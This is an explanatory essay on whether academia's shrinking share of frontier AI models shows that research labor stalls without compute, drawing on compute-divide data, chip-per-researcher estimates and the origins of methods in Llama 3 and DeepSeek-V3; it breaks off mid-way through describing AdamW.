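# Does academia's shrinking share of frontier AI advances show that research labor stalls without compute?

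## What is the argument from academia's decline?

Universities once trained most of the leading machine learning models. Companies now train over 90% of them, and a leading model requires far more computing power than most university departments can afford. Universities still employ many able AI researchers. Some people argue that if those researchers no longer produce the important advances, then talent may be worth little without chips to test ideas on.

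This reading matters outside academia because AI systems have begun to do AI research. A company with an AI system that can do research well can run thousands of copies of it, but it can't copy its data centers. Whether the copies would speed up research depends on how much research labor can achieve with a fixed supply of computing power, and universities seem to have already tested this.

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

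1. Universities have many skilled AI researchers.
2. They have little computing power next to the leading companies.
3. Their share of the advances at the frontier of AI has collapsed.
4. So research work stalls when computing power doesn't come with it.
5. So a flood of research work from AI systems would stall as well, if the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

The first three steps describe a record, though step 3 is vaguer than it looks. Step 4 explains that record by treating the history of universities as a natural experiment, a case where circumstances happen to create the comparison a scientist would have set up on purpose. This works only if chips are the difference that matters, but universities also tend to pay less than companies, hold less data and employ fewer engineers. Step 5 then applies the explanation to the companies with the most chips, and to software instead of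 professors. A person could accept every fact in steps 1 to 3 and still reject both conclusions.

### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, in which a model learns from its data, while FLOP per second measures the capacity of the hardware. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is by Anson Ho and published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 with 24 zeros after it) for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a much more speculative guess of ten times that for OpenAI's o1.

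According to Ho, a leading company spends most of its compute budget on experiment compute, which is used to test ideas, rather than on the final training run of the model it releases. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. For step 2, the relevant gap is therefore in experiment compute, since a university that can't afford to train a frontier model might still contribute a lot to research if it could afford the experiments.

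Research labor is the work of devising, coding, running and interpreting experiments, whether a human or an AI system does it. Using one term for both matters because step 5 follows only if a thousand AI researchers are the same kind of input as a thousand academics.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available when it is released. The standard rises as models improve, so a university group that matched the best model of 2020 today would have done something earlier university groups couldn't, but its model wouldn't count as a frontier model.

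Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. A new method's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute required. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 70% on an exam, and a new method gets another model to 70% with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a gain of 4. A company could use the new method to reach the same score with less compute, or it could use the full 10²⁴ FLOP and get the result that would have required 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. People in the field say that the company's "effective compute" has gone up fourfold, although its hardware hasn't changed.

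As a real example, another newsletter essay from Epoch AI compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same amount of training compute, but the later model does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparisons like this imply a gain of two to five times per year. The essay's best guess for the whole field is about ten times per year, with a range from 2 to 50, and it suggests that better training data probably accounts for much of that gain, more than better algorithms do.

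Step 3 is vague because "frontier advances" can mean either frontier models or the methods that go into them. A professor who finds a method with a gain of 4 raises effective compute as much as a company that buys four times the chips. But if companies train every model that uses the method, the professor gets no credit in a count of who trains the models. This matters for step 4, which draws a conclusion about research labor, because research labor produces methods.

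### Weak, middle and strong claims

People who take academia's decline as a lesson about compute can mean quite different things by it.

The weak claim is that researchers without compute can't train frontier models. This is close to true by definition, given how large the training runs are. A model trained on a university budget that ranked among the most capable in the world would count against it. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample because, although it is a company, by Ho's account it came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A developer might therefore get near the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the compute, on favorable tests. Ho doubts that efficiency can fully close even a tenfold gap in overall compute.

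The middle claim is that researchers without much compute find fewer methods per person that advance the frontier. The comparison has to be per person because companies could otherwise come out ahead just by hiring more researchers. One reason to believe the claim is that some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose compute efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. The standard example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer's efficiency gain over an older design, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone limited to the smaller run would have seen about a quarter of the benefit, though a sixfold gain is still hard to overlook. To test the middle claim, one could identify the important methods in today's frontier models, trace each to the people who found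 it, and check how much compute they had. If university researchers had contributed about as many methods as their numbers would predict, that would count against the claim.

The strong claim is that adding researchers while compute stays fixed adds almost nothing. The university record is much weaker evidence for this than it seems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a university with 100 researchers and 100 chips finds 2 useful methods a year, while a company with 100 equally good researchers and 10,000 chips finds 20. This is what the middle claim predicts. Now suppose the university hires another 100 researchers and buys no chips. It might find 4 methods a year, or 3, or still only 2. The strong claim predicts 2, but comparing the university with the company can't test that prediction, because the two started with the same number of researchers and differed only in chips.

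The strong claim that research labor stalls without compute would be weakened if a laboratory doubled its research staff on the same hardware and began finding methods noticeably faster. It would also be weakened if the number of academics grew, their compute per project stayed flat, and their output of methods that later proved useful at the frontier kept rising.

Only the strong claim justifies the word "stall." If the middle claim is true and the strong claim is false, researchers with few chips make slow progress, but adding more researchers speeds it up. Step 5 would then fail, because a large enough increase in AI labor could still speed up research considerably on the chips a company already has.

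### Who makes the argument

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, came closest to stating the argument from academia outright, in Dwarkesh Patel's April 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. He said that new algorithms and architectures often come from laboratories with many GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) and not from "the GPU-poor parts of the world, like academia." He took this to suggest "that having a lot of hardware is very important," but it was only one of several hints he offered. He also pointed out that software progress has tended to keep pace with hardware progress, and that it sped up in AI at about the time companies began to scale up compute. He added that several of the big innovations of recent years, including the Transformer, were themselves ways of making better use of hardware.

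Besiroglu's larger point was that compute and research labor are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. If they were substitutes, more of one could make up for less of the other. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind early on with much less compute. Ege Erdil, the other guest, replied that this is consistent with complements, because either input can be the one in short supply, and a badly run laboratory can waste any number of chips. He also said that nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less compute, and that an individual researcher who makes do with less may be relying on discoveries by people who have more. Academics are in that position, since they can read what companies publish, so their output with few chips may overstate what labor can do alone. Besiroglu called the data on the question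 "really just quite poor."

A year later Ho wrote that "many of the most notable innovations have come from those with the most compute." His examples are modern language models based on the Transformer, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how a model improves with size) and reasoning models, which he credits to OpenAI and Google. He was writing mainly about Chinese companies and makers of open models rather than universities, and he gave talent as a reason alongside compute, since the rich laboratories probably also have the best people. He doesn't claim that labor without compute achieves nothing. He credits DeepSeek with important new methods, and mentions a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though reproducing a result is easier than finding it.

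Henry Josephson describes a mechanism for the middle claim in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. His team at the University of Chicago found, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds in general, researchers with small budgets can still make discoveries, but mostly ones that matter less at the frontier.

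The plainest statement of the strong claim comes from an opponent, Tom Davidson. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), he imagines a skeptic who says that machine learning is empirical, that experiments take compute, and that once a laboratory has trimmed the waste from its experiments, "it doesn't matter how many AGIs you have" writing the code for new experiments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do a researcher's whole job.) When the defender answers that well-designed experiments could keep progress fast, the skeptic replies that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

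This skeptic reasons from the nature of experiments and never mentions universities. Besiroglu does, but claims nothing stronger than "very important." The five steps above are therefore a reconstruction that combines Besiroglu's observation with the skeptic's conclusion.

Davidson doesn't accept the conclusion, but he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10% to 40%. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on the same hardware. He also uses economists' estimates from other industries to calculate how fast AI research could go with unlimited labor and fixed compute, and gets a maximum of 2 to 100 times the current pace. He finds the low figures implausible, but even at the lowest, research would double its pace rather than stall.

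### Why it matters now

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Long Yue (2026), who reported on the essay for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026).

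Code is an input, though, and people disagree about how much faster it makes algorithmic progress. In early 2025, when Patel brought up a researcher who said that AI saved him many hours a week, Erdil answered that he didn't see the acceleration in the data. The data have since changed. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that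 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

This counts against the view that extra research labor does nothing. It doesn't refute the strong claim, because Anthropic's compute wasn't held fixed as it added AI labor, and fixed compute is the condition in step 5. Anthropic says the trend leads to AI that builds its own successor only "given enough compute." If the strong claim is right, the speedup should level off once the company has more good ideas than chips to test them on.

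The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* appeals to the opposite intuition by comparing two hypothetical AI companies. The first has fewer and slower researchers than AI companies have today, and most people would expect its progress to suffer badly. The second has 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher, each running 50 times faster than a person. Anyone who expects heavy losses in the first company but no great gain in the second needs to explain the difference. Someone who thinks labor and compute are complements can answer, as Erdil did, that labor is the scarce input in the first company and compute is the scarce input in the second. But that answer implies that today's labs, with their particular mix of people and chips, are very near the point where extra labor stops helping, and it needs a reason to believe that they are.

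## How far has academia's share fallen, and how large is the compute gap?

Academic laboratories made about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Besiroglu (who also spoke to Patel), Bergerson and colleagues, calculated these shares from a dataset of 650 notable models. It counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter of notable models from around the same time, so the threshold rose as training runs grew.

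Companies working alone made about 81% of the large-scale models in 2022. The share made by joint company-university teams rose from under 10% in the early 2000s to about 20% since 2012, so part of what academia lost went to teams that included professors and students. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that joint projects also helped academics move into company jobs, which would make these projects an early stage of the companies' takeover.

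Other counts show the same trend. Companies' share of the ten largest models, as a three-year average, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, has the most recent figures, which cover every notable model of 2025, regardless of size. Of the 95 models, companies made 87 (91.6%), joint teams 5, academia 1 and other organizations 2.

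Academia's output of notable models has fallen in absolute numbers as well as in share. Stanford University and Tsinghua University in Beijing each contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, and Carnegie Mellon University contributed to 25. In 2025, universities worldwide together produced one notable model without outside partners.

The growth of training runs explains much of this. Besiroglu and colleagues write that the compute needed to train a model has doubled every six months since the early 2010s, while Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, implies a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the first rate gives 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase, and the second gives 5, or a 32-fold increase. If the price of computation fell at the pace of Moore's law, a department that could just afford to train a typical notable model at the start of the decade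 could afford about one thirty-thousandth of the compute for one at the end, on the same budget.

In 2022, companies alone made 16 of the 23 new models with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and academia alone made one. The largest academic model trained on unlabeled data that Besiroglu and colleagues found was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its makers trained it on a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but they still used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

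### How many chips each side has

The gap in computing resources between universities and companies is often called the compute divide. Besiroglu and colleagues measured it using the hardware that teams reported in their 2021 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. On average, teams with at least one author from a company had hardware about five times as powerful as that of purely academic teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, though others had no better hardware than a typical academic team.

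It isn't clear how many papers this comparison is based on. The chart caption gives 2,333, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519 papers, and the team could infer training compute for only 109 models. Besiroglu and colleagues also say that 65 papers made up about 3% of the conference's papers that year, which implies a total of a little over 2,000. So 2,333 looks like the total number of papers at the conference, and the hardware averages probably come from far fewer papers.

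A fivefold gap is surprisingly small and probably understates the real one. A professor's paper with a single co-author at Google counts as industry work. The figure also compares peak speed, in FLOP per second, without accounting for how long the chips ran. A team whose chips are five times as fast and run ten times as long uses 50 times the compute. The comparison also covers only work that companies chose to publish at a conference, which leaves out most of what goes into a commercial frontier model.

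Universities have bought a lot of chips since 2021. Harvard's Kempner Institute runs one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. An expansion in 2026 brought it to 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 192 RTX PRO 6000s and 144 older A100s, according to the Kempner Institute. The University of Texas has more than 5,000 GPUs and is setting aside over 1,000 of its advanced ones for a generative AI center, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. In August 2026, New York's Empire AI consortium brought a $40 million machine called Beta fully online for universities across the state. The governor called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country, and over 300 research projects were already waiting to use it, according to University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026).

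OpenAI is the easiest company to compare with these because it has disclosed that its computers drew 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI adds each year has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time, then dividing the power by what each type of chip draws. The result is in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

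OpenAI's compute is estimated at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million, so the first is probably about right. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training models, and the other half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

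### Chips per researcher

The half of OpenAI's compute used for research, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, is roughly 760 times the whole Kempner cluster. But OpenAI also employs more people than the Kempner Institute, and the middle claim is about what each researcher can find, so the relevant comparison is compute per person.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times. *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) chart of the company's leadership for The Information, gave the same number in July. Harvard's cluster has a standard policy of limiting each user to 16 GPUs at once, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026).

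| | Harvard's Kempner cluster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 1,144 at most | about 1,743,000 |
| Portion used for research | all | about half |
| People sharing it | many users, with a cap of 16 GPUs each | about 4,500 employees |
| Chips per person | 16 at most | about 194 |

On these numbers OpenAI has about 12 times as many chips per person, or between 9 and 15 times if one uses the ends of Epoch AI's range. Nearly every assumption favors Harvard:

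- The calculation treats all of Harvard's GPUs as full H100s, though 336 of them are slower models.
- It gives every Harvard researcher the maximum. Only 71 people could hold 16 GPUs each before the cluster ran out.
- It divides OpenAI's research chips among all its employees. Many of them work in support roles, as Epoch AI points out, and others work in sales.
- It uses OpenAI's chips from December 2025. The company has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

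If 1,500 of OpenAI's employees do research, each has about 580 chips on average. If 300 people share Harvard's Kempner cluster, each has fewer than 4. Both headcounts are guesses, but they would make the gap about 150-fold. A typical OpenAI researcher with a new idea to test may get far fewer chips than the average, because a few large training runs take up many of the company's research chips for weeks. A researcher at OpenAI probably has between ten and a few hundred times the compute of a researcher at one of the best-equipped universities. Most universities have much less compute than Harvard.

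The caps on users matter as much as the total. DeepSeek's R1, which was close to the frontier when it was released in January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve a fifth of that. At that rate, Harvard's entire Kempner cluster would need a little over 100 days to match R1's training compute, with no one else using it. A researcher with 16 GPUs would need 20 years.

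Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told The Harvard Crimson that projects using many GPUs for months have "largely been absent from academia." He called demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite." The university may spend about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly the same size, open to all its researchers. Sabatini thinks it could double Harvard's AI computing capacity.

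Doubling is slow by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about $25 million every five and a half hours. The best-funded academic projects have come closer to keeping pace. Empire AI's Beta has 11 times the training capacity of Alpha, the consortium's first machine, which started up in 2024. But these projects started from such a small base that the gap is about as wide as before.

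### Where the academics went

A collapse in academia's share of large models could mean that academics kept trying to build them and failed, or that they turned to other work. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for signs of a turn to other work by comparing the 25 largest subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021, covering about 1.2 million publications. They measured how often each subfield's abstracts used words such as "GPU," "billion," "parallelism" and "large-scale," and what share of its papers came from purely academic teams.

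The academic-only share fell most where compute-related words became more common. In the paper's text, a 10% rise in these words went with a 1.73% fall in the share, but the accompanying chart gives a slope of −0.122. The paper doesn't explain how the two figures relate. They would agree if the 1.73% is a relative change, the slope measures the change in the share itself, and academic teams write about 70% of the papers. A 1.73% fall from 70% is a drop of 1.2 percentage points, about what the slope implies for a 10% rise.

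On that reading, the effect is real but modest. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the number of compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts would go with a fall in its academic-only share from 70% to about 62%. The effect was stronger in the subfields closest to today's frontier models, where a 10% rise in compute-related words went with a fall in the academic-only share of 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modeling.

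The word count is a rough measure. The list includes "size," "memory," "days" and "costs," which also appear in papers that use few chips, though Besiroglu and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. A more serious problem is that companies may have entered language research for commercial reasons and brought their GPUs with them. The academic share would then fall as compute-related words became more common, even if no academic lacked chips. The academic share also counts only teams made up entirely of academics, so a professor who starts writing papers with Google researchers drops out of it without doing any less research.

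There is more direct evidence that academics changed what they worked on. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model small enough for universities to run. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the most prominent language papers from companies and universities. The company papers often dealt with the engineering of large training runs, such as how to split a model across many chips or keep training stable, while the university papers rarely did.

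This complicates the natural experiment described in the first section. An ideal experiment would keep many researchers working on the frontier with few chips and count what they found, but many of these researchers left the frontier. The drop in academia's frontier output therefore reflects less research labor on frontier problems as well as less compute, and the data can't separate the two. A defender of the middle claim can reply that academics left because they expected to find little without chips, and that people who know the field well are good judges of that. That's reasonable, but a researcher might also switch because journals reward novelty, or because it's hard to publish a result that a company will beat in six months. Whatever their reasons, their leaving doesn't measure what they would have produced if they had stayed.

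Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that academia will probably play a smaller part in developing compute-intensive methods and in checking the models that companies build. They don't use their data to argue that labor is useless without compute. Most of their recommendations concern checking models: public computing for safety and interpretability research, access to company models for outside researchers, and independent audits.

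### Does a count of models measure research?

Counting large trained models is close to counting compute. This is clearest in the fall from 65% to 10%, because Besiroglu and colleagues selected models by how much compute they used. That selection makes sense for their purpose, which was to learn who was training the biggest models. But it means the result almost by definition supports the weak claim, that researchers without compute can't train frontier models.

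Notable models seem like a fairer test, because a cheap model can be notable. But money gets into that definition too. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the ways into the database that the AI Index uses, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- over 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- over a million monthly users
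- the best performance at the time on a recognized task
- historical importance
- the judgment of Epoch AI's staff that the model is as notable as the others

A company can meet the second condition by spending enough, even if its model contains no new ideas. Companies also reach a million users much more easily than academic labs do. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that problem in an earlier version of the database and left out models that qualified only because they were widely used, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

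Universities are more likely to qualify through citations, which take time to accumulate. The AI Index used a copy of the database from February 12, 2026, when the oldest 2025 models were about 13 months old. A 2025 academic model would have needed 5,000 citations within months to qualify that way, while an expensive company model qualified on the day it was released. Epoch AI also says that it can take months to add less prominent models. Academia's count for 2025 may therefore rise above one, but it would have to rise a great deal to change the overall trend.

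Neither count includes methods. The 2025 count might be 87 to 1 even if universities had invented every important method of the past ten years, so it's weak evidence for the middle claim and weaker evidence for the strong one.

Records on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are a little more informative because a clever method can set a record with modest compute. Across 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, translation and robotics, companies held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020, counting joint work with universities as theirs. So academia did lose ground on a measure that isn't based on model size. But larger models tend to score higher, and by 2020 the easiest way to set a record was often to train a bigger one, so some of the shift still reflects the compute gap.

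### Papers tell a different story

Academia's share of the models fell to almost nothing while its output of papers grew. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers published in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Among the 2024 papers whose type of institution is known, universities wrote 68.1%, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%.

Applying academia's share to the full total gives about 176,000 papers, far more than the whole field published in 2013. About 39% of the papers have no known country, and the same gaps in the affiliation data probably leave many without a known type of institution. But even if 39% had no known type of institution and universities had written none of those, academia would still have published about 107,000 papers. That is more than all institutions published eleven years earlier, so the number of academic papers must have grown, whatever academia's share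 was in 2013.

Most of those papers have nothing to do with the frontier. A count of AI papers includes work on robotics, evolutionary algorithms and systems for storing expert knowledge. It also gives a paper that applies an existing method to a new set of medical images the same weight as one that introduces a new kind of neural network. The count can therefore grow without academic researchers finding anything that makes frontier models better.

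Citations are one way to identify the more important papers. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, and academia produced more of them than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024. Companies produced 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Over the same years, their share of notable models kept growing.

| Measure | Companies | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 91.6% | 1.1% |
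| AI papers, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 6 papers | the most of any sector |

The figure of 6 leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, so at least one of those was joint work. The list can also change as citations build up. Still, a drop from 19 to 6 in two years is large. Companies' models were improving quickly during that time, so it's more likely that their researchers stopped publishing their good ideas than that they suddenly had two-thirds fewer of them.

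### Companies publish less than they find

Companies were less open than universities even before the recent boom. Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether code had been released for 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that introduced new models. Purely academic teams had released theirs 81% of the time, and the researchers' statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for purely industrial teams. They describe this as "32% less likely," but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a company team about 40% less likely to share its code. With only 94 papers, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is probably not due to chance.

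Developers have become more secretive since then. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without any. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code, and only 4 with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

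Company secrecy affects counts of models and counts of papers differently. To sell a model, a company has to reveal that it exists, even if it hides how the model was built. Counts of models therefore still include most of what companies release, although the compute figures behind them depend more and more on outside estimates. Counts of papers miss whatever companies don't publish, and companies have the strongest reasons to withhold the methods that work best. Academia's share of highly cited papers may have risen largely because company researchers are publishing less.

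Secrecy can also hide what academics contribute. When a company uses a professor's published method in a secret training recipe, it doesn't have to cite the paper, and nobody outside can see that the method mattered. But if a company discovers a method and keeps it secret, academics who later find and publish the same method get the credit. So the published record can make academia's share look too small or too large, and the error is probably largest for the newest models.

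## Where did the methods inside today's leading models come from?

Researchers can find out who invented the methods inside a frontier model by listing them and tracing each one to the people who published it, but only if the model's developers explain how they built it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined where the methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from. Both were among the best open models, which anyone can download, when they came out in 2024, and DeepSeek later developed V3 into R1. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He wanted to know whether governments could slow the improvement of AI methods by limiting compute, but his data are also relevant to what researchers can discover with few chips.

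His list has 36 innovations, all from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He chose methods that Meta and DeepSeek put into their models or cited as inspiration, and left out famous methods that they didn't use.

### How much compute did the methods take?

For each method, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model its authors trained, sometimes using figures they gave him. He also recorded the peak speed of their hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. He puts an H100 at about 1,000. Nine of the methods took negligible total compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to check that they work.

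About half of the methods took no more total compute than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half needed no more hardware than 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result for total compute holds up well. Of the 36 methods, 21 took less compute than GPT-2, which used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hardware result is weaker because 13 of the methods have no hardware figure. Of the other 23, 14 used the equivalent of 8 H100s or less. Nine of the 13 without a figure took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each, which would keep 8 H100s busy for at least seven months. If all nine used more than 8 H100s' worth of hardware, then between 39% and 50% of the 36 methods needed no more than that.

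Excluding methods that used negligible compute, Barnett estimates that the total compute behind a new method grew 2.53-fold per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold per year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold per year, so research teams were spending more as well as getting better chips. If the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A Harvard researcher with 16 H100s would need about five years to do that much computation, while the whole Kempner cluster could finish it in under a month.

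These figures are for the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Teams with more hardware ran bigger experiments, and Barnett thinks researchers with limited compute would stop unpromising runs earlier and test ideas at smaller scales.

All eight methods from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and only one came from a university. This isn't strong evidence that the age of low-compute discoveries is over, because the other seven came from Meta or DeepSeek, whose models Barnett was analyzing. Developers know their own recent work best and are more likely to cite it. A low-compute method that a university published in 2024 would also have had little time to get into a model released that year.

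### Seven methods from universities, 29 from companies

Barnett labels each method as academic or industry. The seven academic ones include byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention, which come up below. The others are warp specialization (giving different jobs to different groups of threads on a chip), context parallelism (splitting a long text across many chips) and saving the best training data for the end of a run. Grouping the methods by the compute they took gives this count:

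| Compute behind the method | Universities | Companies | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to GPT-2's total compute and 8 H100s | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| More than that | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| All 36 methods | 7 | 29 | 19% |

The first row includes SentencePiece, a Google program that splits text into pieces. It has no hardware figure, but its total compute was negligible.

Barnett has no label for joint work, which matters in a count this small. At least three of the methods labeled as industry had university co-authors: LLM.int8(), which runs models with 8-bit numbers (University of Washington); ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the training work off the GPU (University of California, Merced); and PTD-P, which splits a model across thousands of GPUs (Stanford). The paper on saving the best data for last, labeled academic, had co-authors at Apple. Counting the three industry methods as academic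 would raise the universities' share from 19% to 28% (10 of 36). Leaving the labels unchanged but dropping the five methods that DeepSeek invented for its own models would raise it to 23%.

By any of these counts, universities do far better on methods than on models. But they published about six times as many AI papers as companies in 2024, so companies supplied roughly 25 times as many of Barnett's methods per paper. That ratio surely exaggerates the difference, since most academic papers have nothing to do with pretraining language models. A fair test of the middle claim, that researchers without much compute find fewer frontier methods per person, would divide the number of academic methods by the number of academics who worked on pretraining, which Barnett doesn't estimate.

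The split by compute is more informative. Universities found over a third of the methods that took little compute and under a tenth of the others, as we would expect if the middle claim were true. If the seven university methods were spread at random across the list, five or more would fall in the low-compute group about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Companies found nine of the 14 methods in the low-compute group, though a well-equipped university lab could have run the published experiments behind every one of them. Access to chips alone doesn't easily explain this. Either company researchers had some other advantage, such as better engineering support or more interest in the problem, or they relied on earlier experiments that they never published.

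### What the university methods do

The table below shows how little compute some of the most widely used methods took. The last column converts Barnett's totals into time on a single H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rate assumed for R1 in the previous section.

| Method | Year | Origin | Total compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Edinburgh | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
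| AdamW | 2017 | Freiburg | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Edinburgh and Zurich | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford and Buffalo | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind | 1.05 × 10²³ | 8 years |

**Byte-pair encoding** splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a 1994 data compression technique. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats. If "l" and "o" often occur together, they become "lo", which can then merge with "w" to form "low". Even if the word "lower" was not in a program's training text, the program can still read it as "low" and "er".

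The three researchers wanted to translate rare words. Their German training text had 1.75 million distinct words, far too many for a network's vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding reduced this to 63,000 symbols and made the text only 12% longer. They trained each network for about a week. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use byte-pair encoding.

**AdamW** is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of data. An older optimizer, Adam, divides each parameter's step by a measure of how large its recent gradients have been (a gradient says which way, and how strongly, to change a parameter). Researchers often add weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step so that the model doesn't fit its training data too closely. The usual way of adding it to Adam put the decay through the same division, so parameters with large gradients shrank too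 little. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the division:

new θ = θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ

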